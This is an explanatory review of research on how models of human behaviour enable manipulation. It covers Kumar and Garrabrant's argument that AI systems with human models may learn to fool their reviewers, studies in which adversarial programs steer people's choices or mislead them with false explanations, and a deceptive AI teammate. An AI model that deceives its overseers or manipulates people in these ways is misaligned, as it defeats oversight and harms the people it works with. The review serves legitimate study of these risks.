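Skinner and Rogers assumed that a person would hold the knowledge and decide what to do with it. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, considers an AI system that holds the knowledge itself. It advises caution about any design for artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle most intellectual tasks) that includes a "human model". A human model is a model of what people want, what they approve of, or how they think or behave. For example, a model that predicts whether a reviewer will approve a proposal is a model of the reviewer's behaviour.

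Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers first run it on made-up city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust those designs more if the system had no model of people. A system with such a model may have produced good designs, designs that people tend to approve, or some mixture, and the reviewers can't easily tell which.

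Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 designs are good, whichever system produces them, and that reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If a system models only transit, reviewers approve 20 percent of its bad designs. They approve 62 designs in all, and 54 of those, or 87 percent, are good. If a system has also learnt what reviewers like, its bad designs look better and reviewers approve 80 percent of them. They then approve 86 designs, but still only 54 good ones, so 63 percent of the approved designs are good. The city could already be 60 percent confident that any given design was good before the review, so it learns almost nothing from an approval in the second case.

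Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit, and compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by practising on past papers. The higher the student's marks, the less reliably they measure her knowledge of the subject. Leaving out the human model only partly solves the problem. Engineers who reject odd designs and adjust the system until it produces acceptable ones also unintentionally select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider that pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, while a system with a human model can search for designs that people will approve every time it produces one.

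The same thing could happen at the lender even if its program has no general intelligence. Suppose a compliance officer reads a sample of the program's messages, and each message she rejects lowers the program's score. The program will then learn what she lets through as well as what customers respond to, and it can influence her through the messages she reviews. The lender could limit the damage by also checking something that doesn't depend on her judgement, such as how many borrowers miss a rent payment within three months. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument applies only where human judgement is the sole check.

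Their other argument concerns mistakes. Engineers rarely build exactly what they planned, so Kumar and Garrabrant want systems similar to the intended one to be safe as well. Their most quoted claim is that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", where design space means all possible systems arranged by how similar they are to the intended one. An error changes how a system uses its knowledge. A badly wrong system whose knowledge is about puzzles pursues some pointless goal, but one whose knowledge is about people could work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make and which loopholes they are likely to miss.

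One of their toy examples is an objective with the wrong sign. A well-meaning bank could make this mistake when it has a program choose which loan offers to send. The bank wants the program to maximise its earnings minus borrowers' losses, but a programmer types a plus instead of a minus. The program then favours offers that increase borrowers' losses, and it can find them only because the bank estimated those losses.

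That closeness depends on the system around the model. If the same error got into a research report on the same customers, it would mislead the report's readers, but the report wouldn't send offers to anyone. The bank's error is dangerous because the program already pursues an objective and can reach thousands of people, most of whom won't know that anything has changed.

### Replies and concessions

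One reader of the essay answered with a story about a police data scientist. Detectives in the department waste time on crimes that nobody solves, so the data scientist wants to train a simple statistical model on past cases to predict which new ones are solvable. The reader asked whether anyone would advise against this because the model is too close in design space to a system designed to commit the perfect crime.

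The example counts against the idea that a model drifts towards misuse by itself, since the police model has no goals and no means of committing a crime. A burglar who stole it might still learn something useful, such as which kinds of burglary go unsolved. The police model also differs from the systems Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about, which already have goals and can act on them. The lender is more like those systems. It has had a sales target and its customers' phone numbers from the start, and may lack only a good model of their behaviour. A university research group with the same model would lack nearly everything else it needed to influence those customers.

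Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the question with Garrabrant in 2021, raised a different objection. People can make a system safer by inspecting and correcting its reasoning, but a system overseen this way is likely to learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. Engineers who insisted on a system that knew nothing about people would have to give up this oversight. Garrabrant answered that manipulation by a system that knows people well and faulty reasoning in a poorly overseen system are both risks, and that researchers had neglected the option of avoiding human models. Shah doubted that any route to safe AI involves very little human modelling, but he favoured steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, where the system has to understand people to do its job.

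Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties with avoiding human models. It isn't obvious how to get useful work out of a system that knows nothing about people, because someone would have to turn every human purpose into a precise technical task. Tasks also carry information about people, since a transit network exists to carry passengers and even an abstract puzzle reflects the people who designed it. And modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. They conclude that human modelling should be done either very well or not at all, though they say their arguments aren't meant to be decisive.

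One of their suggestions was to train AI in computer-generated virtual worlds, where it would be less likely to develop a model of people than if it learned from human text and video. Developers train today's language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so they can no longer rely on the models' ignorance of people as a safeguard. The remaining safeguards are controls on what the models pursue, whom they can reach and who checks their work.

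### When a system gains by changing someone's mind

Whether a system would gain from influencing people depends on how its reward comes about, which engineers can examine separately from how much the system knows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) does this with causal influence diagrams, which show the system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The diagrams help engineers identify which facts the system would benefit from observing and which it would benefit from controlling.

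A simple diagram for a program that recommends news posts, and earns reward when people click, looks like this:

$$\text{posts shown} \;\rightarrow\; \text{reader's opinions} \;\rightarrow\; \text{clicks}$$

Another arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because a reader may click on a post without it changing her opinions. The path through her opinions indicates what *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an instrumental control incentive, because controlling her opinions would be a way to get reward.

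To see why the path matters, suppose that a week of angry posts makes a reader angrier and that she then clicks 12 times. Now imagine the same posts, but with her opinions somehow held where they were, and suppose that she would have clicked only 9 times. The comparison is

$$E[\text{clicks} \mid \text{angry posts, changed opinions}] - E[\text{clicks} \mid \text{angry posts, original opinions}] = 12 - 9 = 3$$

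where $E$ is the average over readers like her. Those 3 clicks are what the program gains by changing her mind. If no path ran through her opinions, the difference would have to be zero. If a path exists, the difference can still be zero, for example because a week of posts hardly moves anyone. So a missing path rules the incentive out, provided the diagram is correct, but the presence of a path only makes the incentive possible. Langlois (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, notes that earlier versions of these tests overstated the incentives.

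The test does not depend on how well the program understands its readers. Even a crude program that learns by trial and error has the path if clicks depend on readers' opinions, and an excellent model of those readers does not create the path if the reward is unaffected by their opinions. Understanding determines how well a system can exploit an existing path. This is the best theoretical reason to think that knowledge and influence can be kept apart, since engineers can sometimes redesign the objective without changing what the system knows, for instance by rewarding the clicks that a reader's original opinions would predict.

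The transit example also has a path from the design to the reviewer's opinion, then to her approval, and then to the system's reward. Any oversight that works through human approval creates a similar path. Giving the reviewer an assistant that points out flaws would make her harder to fool, but her approval would still determine the reward, so the system would still gain by fooling her.

These diagrams have two weaknesses as a test for manipulation. One is that they flag helpful influence too, such as the college's reminders.

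They can also miss what the lender does. Its program reads a customer's overdraft records, infers that she is in distress and sends her an offer. Her distress affects the program's decision and makes her more likely to borrow, but the offer didn't cause it, so no path runs from the decision through her distress to the loan. The program therefore has an incentive to detect her distress but not to cause it. Langlois treats an incentive to respond to something separately from an incentive to control it, and an auditor who looked only for control incentives would clear this lender. Over several offers, the program does gain from her growing distress, because an expensive loan can leave her worse off and therefore readier to take the next one. But the graphical tests cover diagrams with a single decision, and an auditor who drew each offer separately wouldn't see the path from one offer through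 her distress to the next loan.

### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a profit-seeking company that understands its customers better than they do will sometimes, but not always, use that understanding against them. In the model, an online platform offers a customer one product at a time, at a price. Each product is either good, worth 1 to her, or bad, worth 0, and she finds out which only gradually. Good products never produce bad news, while bad ones usually do after a while. Some bad products are "glossy", which means that for a time nothing reveals that they are bad.

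One of their examples is mobile games with impressive graphics and easy early wins. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, adds credit cards and subscriptions with immediate benefits and later costs.

The customer isn't naive. She knows that glossy products exist and allows for them. If $\mu$ is her estimate of the probability that a product is good, then as long as she keeps using it and hears no bad news, her estimate rises according to

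$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \mu(1-\mu)(1-\lambda)\gamma$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability that a bad product is still glossy, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which a bad product without gloss produces bad news. Gloss wears off at rate $\rho$. Her confidence grows more slowly when $\lambda$ is high, because gloss might explain why she has heard no bad news. The platform can estimate what she believes, and it charges $\mu$, the most she is willing to pay.

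At first neither the platform nor the customer knows which products are glossy. The platform offers whichever product she rates highest and moves to the next when bad news arrives. She breaks even on average because she pays the products' average worth. Then the platform starts using data on similar customers and learns which products are glossy for someone like her, but she doesn't realise that it knows.

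Suppose she gives each of two products, A and B, a 50 percent chance of being good. In this model, only bad products are ever glossy, and half of them start out that way. The platform can see from its data that A is glossy and B isn't, so it knows that A is worthless. It also knows that B is more likely to be good than she thinks, because ruling out gloss raises the chance from one half to two thirds.

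If gloss lasts for years, the platform does better with A. She gets no bad news, so her confidence grows and the price rises from 0.50 towards 0.67 for something worth nothing. B is riskier for the platform because it has a one in three chance of disappointing her, in which case she stops paying for it. If gloss lasts only a day, she will soon discover that A is worthless, so the platform prefers to start with B, which has a two in three chance of keeping her permanently. She then starts by paying 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average, so she can expect to gain.

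Acemoglu and colleagues call these the manipulation effect and the helpfulness effect. They prove that when gloss wears off fast enough, the platform's data raise both its profits and the customer's expected welfare. When gloss wears off slowly enough, profits still rise, but the customer loses more than the platform gains. The theorems don't cover the speeds in between.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products lowers the customer's welfare if gloss lasts long, she starts with similar opinions of all the products, and the platform already has enough of them. In the example, a quarter of all products are bad and glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one such product to offer is 76 percent with 5 products and more than 99 percent with 20.

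The platform has the same profit objective and the same channel in both versions of the example, yet the customer gains in one and loses in the other. An objective and a channel are enough to turn the platform's knowledge into influence, but the harm in this example depends on how soon she finds out what she has bought. By the same logic, a lender would have less to gain from promoting bad loans if borrowers could see the full cost in the first week, even if it kept all its data and still cared only about profit.

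Secrecy matters even more, because the whole result depends on the customer drawing no conclusions from what the platform offers her. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a fully rational customer could treat any offer other than the product she already rates highest as an attempt to manipulate her. The platform then couldn't use its data at all. She would be safe from products whose gloss lasts, but she would also turn down better products that the platform had good reason to recommend, so she would lose out whenever gloss is short-lived.

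Several of the other assumptions matter less. The model assumes that the platform knows exactly which products are glossy at the start, but the results still hold if that knowledge contains some error. They also hold if some good products are glossy, as long as bad ones are more likely to be. Mathematics can't establish how long gloss lasts on real platforms or how many products have it. Makhdoumi, in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, gives impulse buying as an example of a force that platforms can predict and "may use" for gain, which is a claim about what they could do. Acemoglu and colleagues also don't know whether such manipulation would last once people got used to platforms that know this much about them. Customers who have bought a few glossy products might start to wonder why they were shown them.

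## Laboratory experiments in which a fitted model steers people's choices

Researchers can test whether a behaviour model helps someone who wants to influence people. In the laboratory, they choose the objective, control everything participants see, and have a program use the model to select what to show. If participants' choices then move towards the objective, the model has probably helped, although a simpler method might have worked too.

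One of the tasks comes from a contest in which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited other researchers to compete at steering people between two options. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, they asked whether quantitative models of choice would work better than the qualitative principles from psychology that people usually rely on to influence choices.

### Practising on a copy of people

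Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, published a general method for this kind of steering in 2020. They start with records of people doing a task while nobody is trying to steer them, and fit a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past forward from one step to the next. After each trial the network takes in what the person chose, whether the choice paid off and what is on the screen now. It then gives a probability for each choice she could make next. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

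$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

Here $a^n_t$ is person $n$'s choice on trial $t$, and $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the network's predicted probability of that choice. A choice predicted with 80 percent probability adds 0.22 to the total, and one predicted with 20 percent probability adds 1.61.

Dezfouli and colleagues then freeze this network and train a second program, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The adversary controls what the frozen network experiences, for example which choices are rewarded, and its score rises whenever the network does what the adversary's objective requires. The adversaries for the two-option task were trained for up to 900,000 steps, which would be far too slow with real people.

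Finally, the adversary interacts with people who weren't in the training data. The frozen network takes the real person's choices as input, instead of making its own, and updates its summary of her. The adversary uses that summary to select what she sees next.

This works only if the network correctly predicts what people would do in situations that the adversary creates, which is a causal question. In two of their three tasks, Dezfouli and colleagues set the inputs at random when collecting the training data, so the network could learn how those inputs affect people. But an adversary may also push people into situations that rarely occurred in the data, where the network's predictions are guesses. To limit this problem, the researchers kept the networks very small, with between three and ten units. They suggest responding to failed steering by adding the new data, refitting the network and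 trying again.

### Steering people between two equally good options

In the two-option task, a person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times and earns one cent for each smiley face she finds. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square would pay. Its objective is to make her choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply make the target pay more.

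Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on 484 people from Dan and Loewenstein's data and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target 70 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from equal rewards.

The adversary managed this by timing the rewards. Suppose a woman picks the target on 80 of the 100 trials. If the rewards fell on random trials, each square would reward her on a quarter of her visits, and she would have no reason to prefer either. Suppose instead that the adversary places all 25 of the other square's rewards on trials where she has a 95 percent chance of picking the target. She will find only one or two of them in her 20 visits to that square, and will reasonably conclude that it rarely gives a reward.

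To examine the tactics in detail, Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary against the frozen network. In one run, the adversary first rewarded the target continuously. Once the network had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the network wasn't choosing that square, and rewarded the target only occasionally to save some rewards for later. If the network switched away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another run used a network that tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square. The adversary placed a reward on the other square just after each such try, when the network was likely to have returned to the target.

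### How accurate the model has to be

All these tactics depend on predicting the next choice, so an adversary trained on the wrong kind of chooser should do badly. Dezfouli and colleagues could check this because they had also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays. That adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time, although nobody had told it how they work. They then swapped the opponents:

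| Adversary trained against | Against simulated Q-learners | Against the network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | about 73% | 58.1% |
| The network fitted to people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Both adversaries lost most of their effect, measured from the 50 percent baseline, when they faced the kind of chooser they had not been trained on. The loss was about 65 percent for the adversary trained on Q-learners and about 80 percent for the one trained on the network fitted to people. A model that learns only roughly as people do is therefore poorly suited to training an adversary to steer them.

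These results all come from simulations, and the last column overstates the performance of the adversary that was trained on the same network used to test it. That adversary reached 76.4 percent in simulation but 70 percent with real people. An adversary trained on Q-learners reached 58.1 percent in simulation and might do better or worse with people, so it is uncertain how much using the wrong model reduces an adversary's success.

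A fitted model may not have been necessary. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a rule they wrote by hand and entered in Dan and Loewenstein's competition, which had the same limits on rewards. They guessed that people like regularity. Their rule pays on every second choice of the target, then on every third, fourth and fifth, so a person who stays with the target can discover a pattern. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. The 262 people who faced the rule chose the target 69.8 percent of the time.

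The two results come from separate experiments with different participants, so they can't show which method is better. They do show that someone with a good guess about human nature can reach 70 percent. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues placed many of the other option's rewards on trials when the person seemed committed to the target, and the adversary had learned to do much the same without any psychological theory. With a fitted model, nobody needs to have the insight, and the same procedure can be applied to a task for which nobody has a good guess. Explicit psychological knowledge also doesn't always help. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), chatbots given a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics swayed people no more than chatbots given only the aim.

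The results for the hand-written rule also give a rough idea of what this kind of steering costs people. Participants who faced the rule collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28, and the rest 24.6. People who explore more may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests a loss of three or four cents each.

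### Inducing mistakes

Dezfouli and colleagues' second task shows what an adversary can do with only a general model of human behaviour. Participants saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for nine out of ten of them and hold back for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, not how many of each kind appeared, and it received no information about the participant, including their performance.

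People in the training data were more likely to press by mistake late in the task, so the adversary moved more of the "hold back" shapes towards the end. It couldn't put them all there, because a burst of them would have made people alert. People made 9.5 errors on average when the shapes were in random order and 11.7 when the adversary chose the order.

Reordering the trials alone added 2.2 errors in 350 trials, which is a small effect but an increase of almost a quarter. Its exact size is uncertain because Dezfouli and colleagues collected the random-order data first and the adversary's data later, instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. They also excluded everyone who made 32 errors or more. If the adversary pushed some people past that limit, the true effect was larger.

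### Taking the most or sharing equally

The third task is a game between an investor and a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor gets 20 units, worth a cent each, and decides how many to send. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled amount to return. Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people invest with a trustee who repaid at random, and fitted a network to their choices. They then used this network to train two adversaries to play the trustee, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

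The profit-seeking adversary played 209 people. It repaid investors generously at first and much less later. If an investor sent only 4 units in an early round, they tripled to 12, and the adversary might return 9. She then came out 5 ahead and had a reason to send more next time. In the last round, when keeping her trust could no longer increase its earnings, it returned nothing.

The equalising adversary played against 155 people. If an investor sends 10 of her 20 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves each of them with 20. If she sends fewer than 5, she stays ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. This adversary therefore also began with generous repayments to build trust, and investments rose over the rounds.

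The profit-seeking and equalising trustees both achieved their goals with people, though slightly less well than in simulation. The profit-seeking trustee earned significantly more than the equalising or random trustee, and the equalising trustee left the smallest gap between the players' earnings. The two relied on the same knowledge and opened with the same tactic, so an investor couldn't have told from the first few rounds which one she was facing. They differed only in the objectives they were given, which supports the theoretical claim that a behaviour model doesn't contain an objective.

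### Explanations designed to produce a decision

The games are very different from the decisions that banks and courts make. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) came closer to those decisions by studying people who had advice from an AI model. Each participant judged 15 cases. Depending on the task, they decided whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was politically biased, or whether a text was toxic.

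Participants saw each case alongside the AI's prediction and an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case had raised or lowered the prediction. For a defendant, for example, the number of earlier crimes might count strongly towards reoffending and age slightly against it. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for producing such scores. Li and Yin changed the scores but kept the predictions the same.

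Li and Yin first fitted a behaviour model for each task, using data from between 42 and 80 people. The model takes in the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and predicts the person's decision. For some participants, they randomly hid or exaggerated some of the scores in the explanations. This provided evidence of how people respond when the explanation changes but the case stays the same.

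To make a new explanation, a program starts with random scores and asks the behaviour model how likely a person is to make the desired decision. It shifts each score slightly in whichever direction raises that probability, and repeats this up to 100 times. In symbols, it looks for

$$\max_{e'} \; P(\hat y \mid x, y_m, e') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = y_m$$

where $x$ is the case, $y_m$ the AI's prediction (1 or −1), $e'$ the list of scores and $\hat y$ the decision the program wants. The condition keeps the explanation plausible, since the scores have to add up to support what the AI predicted. The program never looks inside the AI model, so anyone who controls the display could run it.

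Li and Yin first chose target decisions that would make people discriminate. In the reoffending task, the target was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "won't reoffend" for every white one. In the income task, it was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. Participants were randomly assigned to see either ordinary explanations or explanations meant to steer them toward these decisions. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the steering explanations.

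Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups, such as how often participants wrongly predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend. The gap in these false positives grew significantly in the income and reoffending tasks, with somewhat weaker evidence of growth in the toxicity task. In the political bias task, the gap in false negatives grew instead. They report a clear effect on only one of the two measures in each of three tasks, a narrower result than their conclusion that people are "easily influenced".

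They then used the same behaviour models to help people. The desired decision was now the one recommended by a method that combines the person's judgement with the AI's. This method is usually more accurate than either alone. Participants became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, toxicity, they were already right more than 80 percent of the time with ordinary explanations. This comparison is slightly weaker because Li and Yin recruited the people who saw the helpful explanations in a later round.

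Participants gave little sign of noticing either kind of manipulation. They rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and understandable as the ordinary ones. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI less with the harmful explanations than with LIME's. But ratings are an indirect test, because someone can find an explanation odd and still give it a 4 out of 5, and nobody had suggested to these participants that the scores in the explanations might be false. The false explanations were also harder to spot because LIME's scores often fitted the AI's predictions loosely, and in the income and reoffending tasks the harmful explanations fitted them about as well.

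The helpful explanations were just as false as the harmful ones, because neither described how the AI had reached its prediction. On Susser and colleagues' account, someone who uses the helpful explanations to improve a judge's decisions still manipulates the judge. Under a definition that requires harm, this would not count as manipulation.

Steering people this way can be cheap. Li and Yin paid each participant $1.20 and a possible bonus of $1, so pay for the 80 people behind the reoffending model came to at most $176. The models weren't especially accurate. The one for political bias predicted people's decisions correctly only 65 percent of the time, yet the explanations built on it had one of the clearest effects. This is compatible with the poor transfer between Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries, because the two findings concern different kinds of error. Steering requires knowing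 which way a given change will push a person, and a model can be right about that even if it is often wrong about what she will decide.

### Misleading a team

An attacker can also use a model of trust to damage a group. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), teams of three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions, and the players decided how much influence each member should have. They didn't know that the assistant was working against them. It learned a model of how their trust changed over time and used it to plan how to do the most harm.

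The researchers collected data from 75 people in 25 teams. They tested two trust models, one based on earlier research and one learned from data, and *Learning to Lie* reports that the assistant could harm the team effectively with either. A model based on existing knowledge of people was therefore enough, as the hand-written rule was in the two-option task.

### Steering people towards cooperation

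The largest successor, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), had a benign aim. Groups of four played a game in which a manager handed out units from a common pool of up to 200, and each player decided how many to keep and how many to put back. The units put back grew by 40 percent. If the players kept too much, the pool ran out and the game ended for everyone.

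The researchers used data from several hundred games to train networks to copy how people played. They then trained an AI manager on groups of these copies to maximise the total amount players took home, and compared it with simple rules on 640 new people in 160 groups. Splitting the pool equally usually led to collapse, because players could keep everything and still get a full share next time. Dividing it in proportion to what each player had last put back produced a higher total but permanently shut out anyone who put back nothing. Players took home about 150 percent more under the AI manager than under the proportional rule, and the gains were more evenly spread.

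When a player had kept everything, the AI manager typically gave her nothing for one to five rounds and then made her a generous offer to bring her back. It was also more generous to everyone when the pool was full. Koster and colleagues credit its success to the accuracy of the copies, which behaved almost exactly like the new players.

They also tried to turn what the AI manager had learned into a rule that people could understand. Their preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), gives it as

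$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool, $e_i$ what player $i$ receives and $c_i$ what she put back last time. A full pool is split equally. At 190 units, about a third of it is split equally and the rest goes to players in proportion to what they put back. At 160, almost all of it does. When the researchers explained this rule to players beforehand, it produced about as much as the AI manager and shared it more evenly. They then trained a new AI manager on the additional data. It beat the rule on total earnings but distributed them less equally, and players still preferred the rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand.

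Discovering the policy required the network copies and the AI manager, but the policy still worked when players knew about it. The profit-seeking trustee, by contrast, would probably lose most of its income if investors knew its plan, because no one would send anything in the last round and many would stop earlier.

The benign influence didn't weaken with familiarity either. In another experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new AI manager, but fell under the proportional rule. People have no reason to resist a manager that makes them richer, though they may start to resist a trick once they get used to it.

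### Who is easiest to steer

Dezfouli and colleagues' networks can track a person's choices without explaining them in a way people can understand. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues replace them with four-unit networks, which are small enough to study piece by piece. They examine where such a network would settle if it received the same input repeatedly. In the two-option task, manipulation significantly changed where the network settled after unrewarded choices but not after rewarded ones. This is consistent with an adversary that rewards the target only occasionally, so that people learn to tolerate disappointment.

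George and colleagues also found that the structure of a person's network before manipulation predicted how strongly the adversary would change it, with a correlation of −0.60. Some of that correlation may be an artefact if they measured the change as a difference from the starting point. A person whose starting value was measured too low by chance will seem to have risen afterwards, even if she did not change.

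George and colleagues present their method as a way to audit reward schedules for covert steering. An auditor could look for changes in people's networks before their behaviour visibly shifts. But a company could use the same measurement to identify the most easily steered customers before trying to influence any of them.

### How much depends on control of the channel

Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them holds up well in these experiments, but only because the experimenters supplied the objective and the channel for influencing people. With these in place, the choices of a few hundred people, or a few dozen in Li and Yin's case, were enough to fit a model that could steer choices. The experimenters had to collect new data for each task. A general behaviour model such as Centaur, a language model trained on choices from many psychology experiments,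 might shorten that step.

The adversary in the two-option task had unusually complete control over what a participant learned, because her only information about the squares came from the rewards it let her find. She couldn't ask a friend, look up a review or switch to a competitor, and she gave up her pay if she left. People had a little more freedom in the trust game. An investor could always keep her 20 units, so the profit-seeking adversary had to pay for her cooperation in the early rounds. Similarly, a company may still exploit a customer who can easily leave, but it has to offer her something first.

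The stakes were also tiny. Nobody could earn more than 50 cents from the squares, and an investor who never sent anything would have made $2 in total. Li and Yin's participants were judging strangers whose lives didn't depend on the answer. It isn't obvious that higher stakes would protect people. They might think harder about a real loan or defendant and so be harder to steer, but someone who is worried about rent may think less clearly than a volunteer earning pocket money.

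Shani-Narkiss and colleagues give a rough idea of how much effects can shrink outside the laboratory. Their rule shifted choices by 1.16 standard deviations, which they contrast with an average effect of 0.04 in a meta-analysis of nudges that corrected for publication bias. The nudges were different interventions, mostly without any model of the individual, so the laboratory setting can't account for the whole gap. But a lender that sends a midnight offer controls only one of the many things its customer sees that day. A game or shopping app that decides which actions are rewarded, when they are rewarded and what appears next has control much more like that of the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments.

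## Trials of targeted nudges, tailored messages and persuasive chatbots

A college that texts every student the same message, or a chatbot that gives everyone the same argument, influences some people without using any information about them. To measure how much such information adds, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a generic one. If they compared the tailored message with no message, they couldn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the message itself.

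### Reminding half of the students

Athey and colleagues analysed two trials with over 53,000 community-college students in New York who hadn't renewed their aid application by February. The control group got the college's usual emails, and the rest also got a series of extra emails and texts during the spring. The extra messages raised the share of students who filed by the June deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017 (a gain of 6.4 percentage points) and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018 (12.1 points). The texts used little more than the student's name and the fact that she hadn't filed.

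Athey and colleagues then calculated the effect of reminding only half of the students in 2017. Reminding a random half would have produced half the benefit of reminding everyone, or 3.2 points across the whole student body. Reminding the half least likely to file would have produced less than a third of the benefit, and reminding a half selected with a causal forest would have produced 68 percent. The researchers' preferred policy, which used the log-odds model, would have produced about 75 percent, or 4.8 points. Targeting would therefore have added about 1.6 points over picking at random, compared with the 6.4 points gained by reminding everyone.

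Even those 1.6 points depend on the assumption that the college can't text everybody. Texts are cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no evidence that the reminders discouraged any kind of student. A college that only wants more forms filed should therefore remind all of its students rather than use the model to choose among them. Targeting is worth more to a company whose messages are expensive, for example because they contain a discount, or drive some customers away.

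The preferred policy needed only an estimate of each student's chance of filing without a reminder. In simulations based on the 2017 data, it did well when students' responses varied about as much as they appeared to in reality. The detailed forest performed best overall only when the researchers tripled those differences.

### Why students in the middle respond most

In the log-odds model, a reminder gives every student the same push. If her chance of filing without it is $p$, her log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a reminder that adds 0.5 to them raises her chance to

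$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\,+\,0.5\right)}}$$

The same push then has quite different effects on three students:

| Chance without a reminder | Log-odds without | Log-odds with | Chance with a reminder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.70 | 15.5% | 5.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.70 | 93.7% | 3.7 points |

Athey and colleagues suggest interpreting the log-odds as how worthwhile filing seems to a student after she weighs the money against the hassle. The reminder makes the hassle seem a little smaller or the money a little more valuable, which can be enough to get an undecided student to file. A student who has dropped out may still see no point in filing, and one who always files early would do so without the reminder.

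A small shift in the log-odds changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times the shift. That factor is 0.25 for a student at 50 percent and 0.09 for a student at 10 or 90 percent. The student at 10 percent gains more than the one at 90 percent because the reminder moves her towards 50 percent, where the factor is larger. A shift of 0.5 has its largest effect, 12.4 percentage points, on a student who starts at about 44 percent.

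This explains why it was a mistake to start with the students who seemed to need reminders most, and it helps explain why the opposite rule worked. Since only 37 percent of students filed without the extra messages, the half most likely to file probably included many people near the middle. Giving them priority did better than the causal forest when the college could remind a large share of its students.

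The curve is an assumption that happened to fit these students and this weak nudge. Stronger help, such as an adviser who fills in the form with the student, might most help people who would otherwise never file. If a lender's offers worked like the reminders, the lender would gain the most from customers who were already wavering, whatever the reason.

### Tailoring the words to the reader

A sender can also keep the same recipients and tailor the message to each one. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match readers' psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 people, these messages influenced readers significantly more than ones that weren't personalised.

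Hackenburg and Margetts used a language model to adapt political messages to readers' demographic attributes, and found that the adapted messages were no more persuasive than the others. Teeny and Matz wrote to the journal to warn that this wasn't conclusive evidence against personalised persuasion by AI. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed. They had tested only one language model and one way of prompting it, and they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

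Both results can be right, because the two teams tailored their messages to different things. A reader's age and sex may be poor predictors of which argument will move her, and her personality a better one. The gain from tailoring also depends on how good the untailored message is. If a generic message moves readers by 5 points and a tailored one by 6, improving the generic message by one point removes the gain, even though the tailored message works as well as before.

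The size of the gain also depends on what researchers measure. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) took 10 political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to score how well each would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. In two studies, with 440 and 804 participants, people rated how persuasive they found the ads and answered a questionnaire about their own openness. The mismatch between person $i$ and ad $j$ was

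$$\left|\,z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)\,\right|$$

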